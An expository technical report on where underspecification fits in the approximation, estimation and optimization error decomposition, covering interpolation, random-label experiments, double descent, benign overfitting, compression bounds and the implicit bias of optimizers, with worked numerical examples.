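# Where underspecification fits in the approximation, estimation and optimization error decomposition

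## What do approximation, estimation and optimization error measure?

Statistical learning theory studies how well a rule learned from examples will do on new examples. A trained model usually does worse than the best conceivable one, and the theory splits this shortfall into three parts. Approximation error comes from the limits of the kind of model the designer chose, estimation error from the limits of the data, and optimization error from ending the search for a good model early. The newer term "underspecification" describes a different problem, in which one training procedure can produce many models that score alike on ordinary test data but behave differently when the data change. It is not obvious where underspecification fits in the decomposition, because the standard derivation rules it out by assumption.

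### Risk, hypothesis class and empirical risk minimization

A predictor f is a function that guesses a label y from an input x, such as an image or a patient's record. A loss function scores each guess; for numerical labels, it is usually the squared difference between the guess and the true label. The *risk* of a predictor is its expected loss on data drawn from a given distribution. P denotes the distribution that the training data come from, and R_P(f) denotes the risk of f under P.

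The learner does not know P, so it can compute only the average loss on its n examples, called the *empirical risk* or training loss, R_n(f). A natural method is *empirical risk minimization*, which returns a predictor with the lowest possible training loss. This can fail badly if the candidate predictors are unrestricted. The textbook *Understanding Machine Learning* (Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David, 2014) gives the example of a newcomer to an island who must learn to predict whether a papaya is tasty from its colour and softness. One candidate predictor repeats the recorded label for every papaya in the sample and answers "not tasty" for all others. Its training loss is zero, but it misclassifies half of the papayas in the market, because the example assumes that half of all papayas are tasty.

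So the designer fixes in advance a *hypothesis class* F, the set of predictors that the learner can return. F might be all straight lines, or all the functions that one neural network can compute as its weights vary. Choosing F means making an assumption about the world, and no learner can avoid making one. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David prove that for any learning algorithm that sees fewer than half of the possible inputs, there is some distribution on which a perfect predictor exists but the algorithm has at least a one-in-seven chance of an error rate of 1/8 or more.

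All three classical error terms are differences between risks under P. In practice, people use a model on data from another distribution, Q, and the difference between P and Q is called *distribution shift*. The shift can be small and mundane. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) mentions noise added to images, a changed protocol for gathering the test data, and a new measuring instrument. A held-out test set, which the developer sets aside at random from the original data, estimates R_P but doesn't guarantee anything about R_Q.

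### The three-term identity

The trade-off between the first two terms is old. Bottou and Bousquet (2007), in *The Tradeoffs of Large Scale Learning*, added the third, because they wanted a theory that counted computing time as well as data. Their identity needs four predictors:

- f_Bayes, the best of all possible predictors, whether or not F contains it;
- f_F, the predictor in F with the lowest risk under P;
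- f_n, the predictor in F with the lowest training loss;
- f̂ ("f-hat"), the predictor that training actually returns, whose training loss exceeds that of f_n by less than a tolerance ρ.

The *excess risk* of f̂ is its risk minus that of f_Bayes. It splits as follows:

R_P(f̂) − R_P(f_Bayes) = [R_P(f_F) − R_P(f_Bayes)] + [R_P(f_n) − R_P(f_F)] + [R_P(f̂) − R_P(f_n)]

The first bracket is the approximation error, the second the estimation error and the third the optimization error. The identity holds because R_P(f_F) and R_P(f_n) each appear once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they cancel and leave only the left-hand side. Bottou and Bousquet average every term over the random choice of training set, but the identity also holds for each individual training set.

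The sum would telescope with any two predictors in place of f_F and f_n. This split is informative because each bracket responds to a different thing the designer can change.

Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David define approximation error as the whole risk of the best predictor in F, and note that other writers subtract the risk of f_Bayes, as Bottou and Bousquet do. That subtracted risk is the error no predictor can avoid, because the same input sometimes comes with different labels.

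### How the terms move

Enlarging F can lower the approximation error but cannot raise it, since a larger class has more candidates for f_F. It tends to raise the estimation error, since more candidates can fit the sample well by chance. More data lower the estimation error and do not change the approximation error. A looser tolerance ρ typically raises the optimization error and reduces computing time.

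Bottou and Bousquet left open how the size of the class affects the optimization error. *Modern Methods in Associative Memory* (2025), a tutorial that still uses the three-term split, explains that a larger class takes more computation to bring the training loss within a given distance of its minimum. With a fixed amount of computation, the optimization error can therefore grow with the class.

Which terms matter depends on whether data or computing time is the main limit. If data are scarce and computing time is plentiful, the designer can make ρ close to zero, which leaves the trade-off between approximation and estimation error. If time is scarce, optimizing less accurately and processing more examples can reduce the total error. For classes with a linear parametrization and a convex loss, Bottou and Bousquet found that stochastic gradient descent, which updates the model on one random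 example at a time, is among the worst of the standard methods at minimizing training loss but among the best at reaching low risk in a given time. To leading order, the time it needs to reach a given excess risk does not depend on the size of the training set.

The estimation error is the term that has received most of the theory, and it is awkward to bound. For a predictor chosen before anyone looks at the data, the training loss is an average of n independent draws, so it settles near the true risk as n grows. But the learner picks f_n precisely because it does well on this sample, so its training loss is likely to be too low. *Uniform convergence* deals with this by controlling every predictor in F at once. Let G be the largest gap between training loss and risk over the whole class. The estimation error is itself a telescoping sum:

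R_P(f_n) − R_P(f_F) = [R_P(f_n) − R_n(f_n)] + [R_n(f_n) − R_n(f_F)] + [R_n(f_F) − R_P(f_F)]

The middle bracket cannot be positive, because f_n has the lowest training loss in F. Each outer bracket is at most G, so the estimation error is at most 2G. For a class of functions that are linear in their d parameters, with bounded data and a well-behaved loss, the average of G is at most a constant times √(d/n). If training stops within ρ of the minimum, the sum of estimation and optimization error is at most a constant times ρ + √(d/n), by the same argument. Bottou and Bousquet call this rate pessimistic in many important cases. Under stronger conditions, the error falls nearly as fast as 1/n.

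For a finite class of predictors with losses between 0 and 1, Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David show that 2·log(2|F|/δ)/ε² examples are enough to bring the estimation error below ε with probability at least 1 − δ, where |F| is the number of predictors in the class. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, 2,120 examples are enough for a class of a thousand predictors, and 3,501 for a class of a million. The number of examples grows only with the logarithm of the class size, but that logarithm grows in proportion to the number of parameters, so the formula gives a much larger number for large models.

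### Straight lines and a parabola

Suppose y = x² with no noise, and x is uniform on the interval from 0 to 1. Let F be all straight lines and let the loss be the squared difference. Every line in F has some error because no straight line fits the whole curve. The line with the lowest expected loss under P has a slope equal to the covariance of x and x² divided by the variance of x, which is (1/12)/(1/12) = 1, and its intercept is 1/3 − 1/2 = −1/6.

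Now let the training set be the two points (0,0) and (1,1). The only line through both is y = x, which is f_n. Suppose the optimizer starts from the flat line y = 0, keeps the intercept at zero, raises the slope in steps and stops at a slope of 0.9.

| Predictor | Formula | Risk under P | Training loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| f_Bayes | x² | 0 | 0 |
| f_F | x − 1/6 | 1/180 | 1/36 |
| f_n | x | 1/30 | 0 |
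| f̂ | 0.9x | 1/50 | 1/200 |

The approximation error is 1/180, or about 0.006. The estimation error is 1/30 − 1/180 = 1/36, or about 0.028, so having only two training points adds five times as much risk as restricting the model to straight lines. The sample is not unusual, since the fitted line's average risk over all pairs of inputs drawn at random from the interval is also exactly 1/30. The optimization error is 1/50 − 1/30, or about −0.013. The three terms add up to 0.02, the risk of the line 0.9x.

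The optimization error can be negative because it compares risks under P, while the optimizer is designed to reduce the training loss, and reducing one does not always reduce the other. Here the exact fit to the sample lies too high over the whole interval, and a less exact fit happens to lie closer to the parabola. On other samples a less exact fit increases the risk, so the error is positive. If every two-point fit is scaled down by a factor of 0.9, the average risk rises slightly, from 0.033 to 0.035. For neural networks that estimate statistical parameters, Rödder, Hentschel and Engelke (2025), in *Theoretical guarantees for neural estimators in parametric statistics*, describe the optimization error as "typically negative", because practitioners deliberately stop training early or penalize large weights to avoid overfitting.

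Papers differ on which of the two quantities they call "optimization error." Meng, Wang and colleagues (2016), in *Generalization Error Bounds for Optimization Algorithms via Stability*, use the term for the difference in risk and call the distance from the minimum of the training objective "convergence error." In the example, the convergence error, measured in training loss, is 1/200 and the optimization error is −1/75. Chen, Jin and Yu (2018), in *Stability and Convergence Trade-off of Iterative Optimization Algorithms*, use "optimization error" for the gap in training loss, which can never be negative. The definition matters when reading their theorems. For convex losses, Meng and colleagues infer that generalization improves as training continues, but their proof shows only that an upper bound on the excess risk shrinks. The risk itself can rise while the bound falls, as it would in the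 example if the optimizer continued from 0.9x to x. This report follows Bottou and Bousquet in using "optimization error" for a change in risk.

### Two ways for a class to be wrong

*Misspecification* means that the truth is not in the hypothesis class. The parabola is not a straight line, so the class in the example is misspecified, with an approximation error of 1/180 under P. Bottou and Bousquet treat this as the normal case. Theorists who study idealized agents call it *non-realizability*, and for them F is the agent's set of candidate models of the world. *Embedded World-Models*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the theory of such agents, gives a reason to expect that F will not contain the true model. An agent that is part of its environment would have to model itself in every detail, and the model would need to be as large as the agent.

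*Underspecification* concerns the choice of predictor within the class. D'Amour and colleagues call a training pipeline underspecified when it could return many predictors with similar risk under P. They compare it to a system of linear equations with more unknowns than equations, which has many exact solutions. Neither misspecification nor underspecification implies the other. A class can contain the true function along with many others that perform as well under P. The class of straight lines in the example is misspecified, but only one line has the lowest risk under P.

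### "Well defined and unique"

Just before stating the decomposition, Bottou and Bousquet assume, "for simplicity", that the three reference functions f_Bayes, f_F and f_n are "well defined and unique". This holds for lines fitted to the two points (0,0) and (1,1). Without the point (0,0), f_n is no longer unique, because every line through (1,1) has a training loss of zero. Among these equally good fits, y = x has an estimation error of 1/36, while the flat line y = 1 has a risk of 8/15 and an estimation error of 19/36.

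The split between estimation and optimization error is then arbitrary. Suppose training returns the flat line. If f_n is also the flat line, the estimation error is 19/36 and the optimization error is zero. If f_n is y = x, the estimation error drops to 1/36 and the optimization error becomes 1/2, although the optimizer reached an exact minimum of the training loss. The total is the same either way. The problem is that training returned one minimizer when a much better one was available, and neither label describes that.

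Rödder and colleagues also assume that minimizers are unique, and regard this as harmless. They write that if there are several minimizers, one could choose any of them, or replace the risk of the minimizer with the lowest risk in the class. That works for f_Bayes and f_F, at least under P, because all minimizers of R_P have the same R_P by definition. It does not work for f_n, because functions with the same training loss can differ in every other respect, including R_P.

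When data are plentiful for the size of the class F, the choice of minimizer matters little for risk under P. The uniform convergence argument does not assume a unique minimizer, so it applies to every minimizer of the training loss, and all of them have a risk under P close to the best in F. This guarantee weakens when F is rich enough to fit every training example exactly, as large neural networks often can. It also does not extend to Q, because two predictors with identical risk under P can have very different risks on other data. Where underspecification fits in the decomposition therefore depends on whether the minimizer is assumed to be unique and on what replaces that assumption.

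## What breaks when a network fits its training data exactly?

The three-term identity is algebra, so it still holds under *interpolation*, when a network fits every training example exactly and reaches zero training loss. But the empirical risk minimizer f_n is no longer unique, so the estimation error has no single value. Uniform convergence, the usual way to bound that error, also gives bounds too large to be useful.

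Large models usually have more than one minimizer. Xie, Chou and colleagues (2020), in *Overparameterization and generalization error*, note that this often happens once a model has more parameters than training samples. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, point out that empirical risk minimization is an incomplete procedure until someone chooses a hypothesis class and a way to break ties.

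### The best and the worst exact fit

Suppose that for any function f in F and any finite set of labelled points, F also contains a function that fits those labels exactly and differs from f only very close to those points. Suppose also that the loss lies between 0 and 1 and that no single input has positive probability under P.

Suppose we alter f_F, the best predictor in F, close to the training inputs so that it gives every training label. The altered function has zero training loss, and we can bring its risk as close as we like to that of f_F by making the altered regions small enough. If we alter the worst function in F in the same way, the result also has zero training loss, but it is still wrong almost everywhere the worst function was wrong.

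In a two-class problem where 10% of the labels are random errors, f_F might have an error rate of 0.1, and the function that always predicts the other class would then have an error rate of 0.9. The estimation error is about 0 if f_n is the altered version of f_F and about 0.8 if f_n is the altered version of its opposite. More data do not narrow this range as long as F can still fit them.

Let f_best be an exact fit with the lowest risk under P, or as near to the lowest as we like. The estimation error then splits once more:

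R_P(f_n) − R_P(f_F) = [R_P(f_best) − R_P(f_F)] + [R_P(f_n) − R_P(f_best)]

In a rich class the first bracket is close to zero, so nearly all of the estimation error is in the second, which depends on the choice among functions that fit the sample equally well. Sterkenburg and colleagues avoid the ambiguity by defining estimation error as the risk of the predictor that the algorithm returns minus the risk of the best predictor in the class. This merges the estimation and optimization errors into one well-defined number, but that number doesn't show how much of the error comes from too little data and how much from a poor choice among exact fits.

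Real networks come close to this kind of richness. In *Deep lifts*, Madhow and Wang (2026) construct a small component that produces narrow spikes at chosen training points, and attach it to a network that computes the true function. This shows that a network can fit corrupted labels exactly and still compute almost the same function elsewhere. They use the construction only for a proof and do not expect training to produce such spikes.

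### Random labels

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues made this problem famous with an experiment in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016). They trained standard image classifiers on CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 small pictures in ten classes, then replaced every training label with a random one and trained the same networks again. They did not change the network, its size or the optimizer settings.

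A version of the Inception network with about 1.65 million parameters, trained without explicit regularization, fitted 100% of the training labels, whether they were true or random. Its test accuracy was 85.75% with the true labels and 9.78% with the random ones, about what guessing would achieve. Fitting the random labels took longer by only a small constant factor. The networks also fitted images made of random pixels. On ImageNet, with a million random labels from 1,000 categories, training accuracy reached 95.20%.

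These results undermine bounds that depend only on the class F. *Rademacher complexity*, a standard measure of capacity, is the average success of the best function in F at matching random labels. If F can match almost any random labelling, its Rademacher complexity is close to the maximum of 1, and the resulting bound is trivial. The √(d/n) rate for classes with d parameters, used as a rough guide, is also uninformative. With 1.65 million parameters and the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, it gives 5.7, which is above the maximum possible error rate of 1.

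Zhang and colleagues also prove that a two-layer network with 2n + d parameters can produce any labelling of n inputs in d dimensions. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers, so 123,072 parameters are enough for all 60,000 training and test images, if no two are identical. Some network of that size therefore classifies every training image correctly and every test image incorrectly. This network is a finite version of the worst exact fit, and it has less than a tenth as many parameters as the Inception network.

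Networks that fit their training data exactly can still differ widely in test accuracy. Without regularization, several architectures reached 100% training accuracy on the true labels, but their test accuracy ranged from 50.51% for a plain network with one hidden layer to 85.75% for Inception. Adding random cropping and weight decay (a penalty on large weights) raised Inception's test accuracy only to 89.05%, a change much smaller than the gap between architectures. Zhang and colleagues conclude that such explicit regularization is neither necessary nor sufficient for good generalization.

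### The limits of uniform convergence

One response was to look for finer measures of complexity than the number of parameters, such as the size of the weights. The thesis *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) examines many bounds based on such measures and finds that they can fail to reflect how generalization improves as the training set grows. It traces this weakness to uniform convergence itself, as Nagarajan and Kolter had done in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning* (2019).

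Uniform convergence can fail even when it is applied only to the predictors that training can return, rather than to all of F. For example, let x be uniform on the interval from 0 to 1 and let the true label always be 0. Suppose an algorithm returns the function that is 1 at the mirror images 1 − x_i of the training inputs and 0 everywhere else. The algorithm generalizes perfectly, with zero training loss and zero risk. But on the mirrored sample it would have returned a function that is 1 at every actual training input, so that function's loss on the actual sample is 1 while its risk is 0. The largest gap between training loss and risk among these predictors is therefore 1, which makes a bound based on that gap vacuous.

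In this toy case the gap is harmless, because the function that causes it has a higher loss on the sample than its risk. A bound that counted only gaps in the other direction would avoid the problem. But such a bound doesn't help for a rich class taken as a whole, because the worst exact fit has zero training loss and a very high risk.

The classical theorems still hold. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) stresses that a class is learnable under every distribution exactly when its capacity is finite. But a guarantee that must cover every distribution and every minimizer is too coarse for networks trained on natural data.

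### Double descent

The trade-off between approximation and estimation error suggests that risk follows a U-shaped curve, first falling and then rising as the model class grows. Belkin, Hsu, Ma and Mandal (2019) drew attention to a second fall. Risk tends to be high near the size at which the model can just fit the training data, then falls again as the model grows. They showed this *double descent* in random forests, random feature models and two-layer networks. According to Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, physicists and computer scientists had described the effect as early as 1989.

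When a model is just large enough to fit the training data exactly, there may be only one exact fit, and it has to match the noise however much that distorts it. A larger model has many exact fits, some of which generalize better. Whether the risk falls depends on which one the training procedure finds.

Xie and colleagues study a model simple enough for exact calculation. The unknown function is a sum of waves e^{ikx} with random coefficients, where the variance of the kth coefficient is proportional to 1/(k+1)². The training data are the function's noiseless values at n equally spaced points. Waves k and k + n have identical values at those points, so the data determine only the sum of their coefficients, and the learning method has to divide that sum between them.

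Suppose there are sixteen waves and four sample points, with the problem scaled so that always predicting zero has a risk of 1. The table compares two rules for choosing among exact fits. The plain rule picks the coefficients with the smallest sum of squares. The weighted rule minimizes the same sum after multiplying the square of coefficient k by (k+1)², which penalizes high frequencies more.

| Waves in the class | Exact fits | Risk, plain rule | Risk, weighted rule |
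|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | none in general | 0.275 | 0.275 |
| 3 | none in general | 0.226 | 0.226 |
| 4 | one | 0.203 | 0.203 |
| 8 | infinitely many | 0.536 | 0.183 |
| 16 | infinitely many | 0.750 | 0.180 |

With sixteen waves the class contains the true function, so the approximation error is zero, and both rules reach zero training loss. The plain rule divides each sum equally among four waves and does little better than predicting zero. The weighted rule gives most of the sum to the lowest frequency, which is usually where it belongs. Enlarging the class beyond four waves therefore appears harmful if we look only at the plain rule, and helpful if we look only at the weighted one. The weighted rule works here because the generated functions tend to have larger coefficients at low frequencies; it would do badly if high frequencies had the larger coefficients.

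### How an exact fit can absorb noise

Labels in practice contain errors, and an exact fit reproduces all of them. Overfitting is called *benign* when this does little harm to predictions on new data. Bartlett, Long, Lugosi and Tsigler (2020) analyzed benign overfitting in linear regression, but only for the exact fit with the smallest norm, meaning the smallest sum of squared coefficients. Gradient descent finds this fit in linear models if it starts from zero. *Towards an Understanding of Benign Overfitting in Neural Networks* (Li, Zhou and Gretton, 2021) credits that analysis with the first bounds on the risk of an exact fit for a finite sample, and notes that the upper and lower bounds match.

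Chatterji, Long and Bartlett (2022), in *The Interplay Between Implicit Bias and Benign Overfitting in Two-Layer Linear Networks*, give a special case that makes the mechanism visible. The inputs vary strongly, with variance 1, in k directions, and weakly, with a small variance ε, in all the others. There are p directions in total, many more than the n examples. Up to constants, the noise in the labels adds

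σ² · (k/n + n/p)

to the risk, where σ² is the variance of the noise.

The first term is the usual error from estimating k coefficients from n examples. The second comes from the weak directions, which are so numerous that the weak parts of any two inputs are nearly at right angles. Each weak part has a squared length of about εp. To absorb an error e_i in the label of example i, the smallest-norm fit adds about e_i/(εp) times the weak part of x_i to its coefficients, which moves the prediction at x_i by about e_i. The weak part of a new input from P is nearly at right angles to those of all the training inputs, so the absorbed errors add only about σ²n/p to the expected squared error of its prediction. With 1,000 examples, 10 strong directions and 100,000 weak ones, each term is 0.01.

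The total variance of the weak directions, εp, must also be small compared with n. Otherwise the weak directions absorb part of the signal along with the noise.

This result has two limits that matter for underspecification. First, it applies to only one of infinitely many exact fits. Adding any vector at right angles to all the training inputs leaves the training loss at zero and can raise the risk without bound. Second, the noise is harmless only because new inputs vary so little in the weak directions. If a deployment distribution Q had a hundred times as much variance in those directions, the same calculation would give an extra risk of about σ² instead of σ²/100, even though the model is the same.

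Li and colleagues extend the analysis to a two-layer network whose first layer is random and fixed. They split its excess risk into misspecification, bias and variance, and set misspecification to zero, reasoning that it is likely to be much smaller than the other two in very large models. This simplification is common in the theory of interpolation, and results that rely on it are of little use for comparing misspecification with selection.

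### Wilson's objection

Wilson argues that benign overfitting, double descent and the success of very large models don't require a new theory of generalization. He attributes all three to a *soft inductive bias*, which combines a hypothesis class that rules nothing out with a preference for some of its members over others. Theorems that handle such preferences have existed for decades.

The simplest of them assigns every predictor f a weight π(f) before anyone sees the data, with weights that add up to at most 1. For a loss between 0 and 1, with probability at least 1 − δ, every f in a countable class satisfies

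R_P(f) ≤ R_n(f) + √( [log(1/π(f)) + log(1/δ)] / (2n) )

By Hoeffding's inequality, the risk of a predictor fixed in advance exceeds its training loss by more than t with probability at most exp(−2nt²). The proof assigns each predictor f a failure probability of π(f)δ and solves for t, which gives that predictor's margin. The failure probabilities sum to at most δ, so with probability at least 1 − δ no predictor in the class exceeds its margin. If all the weights π(f) are equal, the bound depends on the size of the class, as the classical one does, but if they are unequal, a predictor with a large weight gets a tight bound however large the class is.

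One natural choice is to give more weight to predictors with short descriptions. One can then compress a trained network and use the file size as its description length in the formula. Suppose a network fits 50,000 examples exactly and compresses to 1,000 bytes. With δ = 0.05, its error rate is at most about 24%. If the same network had to fit 50,000 random labels from ten classes, its description would need at least 3.3 bits per label, or about 166,000 bits, and the bound would exceed 1. The formula therefore distinguishes between the true-label and random-label runs of the random-label experiment, which Rademacher complexity cannot do.

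Under the same bound, the worst exact fit, a predictor with zero training loss and risk near 1, cannot have a description much shorter than 2.9 bits per example. Such predictors exist in a rich class, but they have to store something like a list of the training examples as exceptions.

*PAC-Bayes* bounds extend the idea from one predictor to a probability distribution over predictors, and they become tighter when many predictors do equally well. Wilson reports one such bound, from Lotfi and colleagues (2022), which guarantees with at least 95% probability that a network with millions of parameters has an error of at most 16.6% on CIFAR-10. He adds that these bounds can improve as models grow, because larger trained models often compress to smaller files.

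His demonstrations use models much simpler than neural networks. A polynomial of degree 150, with a penalty on its coefficients that doubles with each power of x, fits structured data sensibly and can also fit pure noise. A Gaussian process, a classical method with no layers to train, reproduces the results on CIFAR-10 with partly randomized labels. A linear model with random features shows double descent. These results are good evidence that such behavior is not unique to deep learning.

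Wilson also concedes that it matters which of many equally good fits training selects. His diagram shows that with a large model class and no preference among such fits, training will often end in a solution that generalizes poorly. In his explanation of double descent, once many parameter settings fit the data perfectly, the loss no longer determines which one is selected, so something else must. He disputes the claim that interpolation is mysterious, but his argument still depends on the choice among minimizers, because his bounds are small only if training returns a heavily weighted predictor. The bounds also apply only to R_P, so two exact fits whose compressed files are the same size get the same bound, however differently they behave under Q.

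### Where the preference comes from

Wilson argues that training tends to find solutions that generalize well mainly because, among the parameter settings of a large network that fit the data, they vastly outnumber those that generalize badly, rather than because of the optimizer. He cites experiments by Chiang and colleagues with "guess and check", which draws random parameters until a draw fits the data. The resulting networks generalized about as well as those trained in the ordinary way.

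Later work gives this view partial support. Madhow and Wang study a network of width W and depth D whose parameters are drawn uniformly at random from all settings that fit the n training examples. If a much smaller network of width w and depth d can explain the data, the randomly drawn network is wrong on a fraction of inputs of order wdWD/n, up to logarithmic factors. This holds because a large network can contain the small one in a huge number of ways. For w = 10, d = 3, W = 1,000 and D = 10, the product wdWD is 300,000, while the large network has about nine million weights. The result is weaker when labels are noisy. If an adversary corrupts a fixed fraction of the labels, the bound is about W times that fraction, so at width 1,000 it is informative only if well under one label in a thousand is wrong.

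In *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues (2025) found that guess and check can fail in *matrix factorization*, where a product of matrices has to reconstruct an unknown matrix from a few measurements. For certain activation functions, they prove that guess and check gets worse as the factorization gets wider, until it does no better than a random draw that ignores the training data. With linear activations and a suitable normalization, it improves with depth and becomes perfect as depth goes to infinity. Gradient descent did well throughout their experiments. They also report that Peleg and Hein found confounding factors in the experiments of Chiang and colleagues and reached the opposite conclusion for wide networks. Whether most exact fits generalize well therefore depends on the architecture, and the evidence for realistic networks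 is mixed.

Sterkenburg and colleagues raise a more basic difficulty. Classical theorems connect the simplicity of a *class* of models to good generalization. Recent explanations of interpolation appeal instead to the simplicity of an individual *model*, such as a small norm or a short description, and in their view no theorem connects that property to generalization. Calling this property "simplicity" makes a substantive assumption look like a familiar methodological principle.

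Wilson's bound applies to individual predictors, but its value depends on weights assigned to them in advance. The bound holds for any such weights, and any given predictor counts as simple under some choice of them. Two analysts who choose different weights will therefore compute different bounds for the same network, and both will be valid. The theorem shows that a predictor will probably generalize if the weights favour it and it fits the data. It doesn't explain why predictors that can be stored in short computer files so often fit real images. Wilson argues that real-world data and neural networks share a bias towards short descriptions, and he cites experiments in support. This is an empirical claim, separate from the theorem, and his explanation depends on it.

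## What decides which minimizer training returns?

A training procedure tends to reach some of the exact fits in a rich class and not others, even though the training objective does not favor them. This tendency is its *implicit bias*. For linear models, a short derivation gives it from the optimizer and the starting point. For deep networks, researchers disagree about how much of it comes from the optimizer and how much from the architecture.

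### Gradient descent on a linear model

A linear model predicts w·x, a weighted sum of the input's features. If the loss on example i is ½(w·x_i − y_i)², its gradient is (w·x_i − y_i)x_i, which is a multiple of the training input x_i. Each step of gradient descent or stochastic gradient descent therefore only adds multiples of training inputs to the weights. If training starts at w_0 and ends at an exact fit w*, then w* − w_0 is a sum of multiples of training inputs.

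Let v be any other exact fit. Since v and w* make the same prediction on every training input, v − w* is at right angles to all of those inputs, and so also to w* − w_0. By Pythagoras' theorem,

|v − w_0|² = |v − w*|² + |w* − w_0|²

Gradient descent therefore ends at the exact fit closest to its starting point. If it starts from zero, this is the exact fit with the smallest norm.

Suppose the only training example has input x = (1,2) and label y = 5. Every pair of weights with w_1 + 2w_2 = 5 fits it exactly. Gradient descent starting from (0,0) with a step size of 0.1 moves to (0.5, 1), then to (0.75, 1.5), and halves the remaining error at each step as it converges to (1,2). If it starts from (3,0), it also moves in the direction (1,2), but it converges to (3.4, 0.8).

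Other optimizers reach different exact fits. Sign-based descent uses only the sign of each gradient component, so from zero it raises both weights equally. With small enough steps, it ends at (5/3, 5/3), the exact fit whose larger weight is as small as possible.

*Mirror descent* is a family of methods that includes gradient descent. The designer chooses a convex function Ψ of the weights, called the *potential*, and the method updates the gradient of Ψ instead of the weights. If training starts at the minimum of Ψ, where this gradient is zero, the gradient remains a linear combination of the training inputs. An exact fit has the lowest Ψ of all exact fits if and only if its gradient has this form. Choosing half the squared norm as Ψ gives ordinary gradient descent.

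Even the units of the inputs affect which minimizer training returns. If the first input is measured in units a tenth as large, its value becomes 10, and gradient descent relies on it much more. The last row of the table converts the resulting weights back to the original units.

| Training procedure | Exact fit it reaches | Prediction on (2,1) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent from (0,0) | (1, 2) | 4 |
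| Gradient descent from (3,0) | (3.4, 0.8) | 7.6 |
| Sign-based descent from (0,0) | (5/3, 5/3) | 5 |
| Mirror descent, Ψ close to the sum of absolute weights | about (0, 2.5) | about 2.5 |
| Gradient descent from (0,0), first input in smaller units | about (4.81, 0.10) | about 9.7 |

If every input under P is a multiple of (1,2), all five fits make the same predictions under P, so no held-out test set from P can distinguish them.

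### Which exact fit is best?

Varma and Hassibi (2025), in *Optimal Implicit Bias in Linear Regression*, looked for the potential that leads to the lowest risk. They assume Gaussian inputs and noise, and let the number of examples n and the number of weights p grow together at a fixed ratio δ = n/p below 1. They consider every potential that is a sum of convex functions of the individual weights. If the inputs vary equally in all directions, no such potential gives a risk below

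σ²/(1 − δ) + (1 − δ)/I

where σ² is the variance of the label noise and I is the Fisher information of the distribution that the true weights come from. For weights with variance 1, I equals 1 if the distribution is Gaussian and is larger otherwise. The first term is the cost of fitting the noise, which no exact fit can avoid. The second is the error that remains because there are fewer examples than weights. More examples reduce the second term but increase the first, because the model then has less freedom to absorb noise harmlessly.

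With Gaussian weights and equal input variances, the smallest-norm fit reaches this bound, so ordinary gradient descent from zero is optimal. With unequal variances, the best potential penalizes the squared weight in a direction of variance s in proportion to s/(σ²/(1 − δ) + s). One simulation mixes directions with variances 4 and 0.1. With half as many examples as weights, the best penalty on the high-variance directions is 2.7 times the penalty on the low-variance ones when σ = 0.3, and 8.7 times when σ = 0.7. When labels are noisier, the best fit makes more use of the low-variance directions, where absorbed noise does little harm, as in benign overfitting. The smallest-norm fit was close to the optimum at σ = 0.3 and clearly worse at σ = 0.7.

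A preference that matches the structure of the signal doesn't always help. The exact fit with the smallest sum of absolute weights tends to set many weights to zero. When only about 30% of the true weights were non-zero, this fit beat the smallest-norm fit for some values of δ at σ = 0.3, but did much worse at σ = 0.7.

The best exact fit therefore depends on the signal, the input variances and the noise. These results concern risk under P. If labels are noisy and the input variances differ under Q, a different exact fit can be best under Q.

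The theory covers only linear models, but the choice of potential also matters in deep networks. In an experiment cited by Varma and Hassibi, Azizan and Hassibi (2019) trained ResNet-18, an image network with 11 million weights, on CIFAR-10 with several versions of mirror descent. A potential based on the tenth powers of the weights, which mainly penalizes the largest ones, gave better test accuracy than stochastic gradient descent, while one based on the absolute values of the weights gave worse accuracy.

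### Maximum-margin classifiers

Logistic loss, the usual loss for classification, has no minimizer when a linear classifier can label every training example correctly. Let each label y be +1 or −1, and let the classifier predict the sign of w·x. The loss on an example is log(1 + e^(−m)), where m = y(w·x). If w classifies every example correctly, every m is positive, so doubling w doubles every m and lowers the loss. The weights therefore keep growing during training, and only their direction can converge. *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Soudry et al., 2018) proved that this direction converges to the *maximum-margin* classifier, whose boundary is as far as possible from the nearest training example.

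For example, suppose there is a positive example at (1,0) and a negative one at (−4,−3). Weights in the direction (1,0) put the boundary at a distance of 1 from the positive example and 4 from the negative one. Any other direction brings the boundary closer to the positive example, so (1,0) is the maximum-margin direction. Gradient descent from zero starts in the direction (5,3), because both examples initially affect the gradient equally. But the influence of an example on the gradient is 1/(1 + e^m), which shrinks rapidly as m grows. At w = (5,0), m is 5 for the near example and 20 for the far one, so the near example has about three million times as much influence per unit of input. From then on, almost all growth is in the direction (1,0).

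The starting point has no lasting effect on the direction here, because the weights eventually grow much larger than it. In least-squares regression, by contrast, training never changes the part of w_0 at right angles to the training inputs. The direction converges slowly because, once m is large, the weights in the example grow only as the logarithm of training time. Stopping early can therefore leave the direction far from its limit.

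### What theorists have proved for deep networks

Chizat and Bach (2020) proved a similar maximum-margin result for networks with one hidden layer, in the limit of infinite width. Park, Pelakh and Wojtowytsch (2023), in *Minimum norm interpolation by perceptra*, write that they know of no counterpart for regression with neural networks. In general, training a network is not guaranteed to reach an exact fit, let alone the one with the smallest norm. For deep linear networks, which multiply several weight matrices with no nonlinearity between them, *An Unconstrained Layer-Peeled Perspective on Neural Collapse* (2021) lists results in which gradient descent finds a low-rank approximation, a matrix with few independent rows. The survey *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022) describes the theoretical understanding of generalization in deep learning as still limited.

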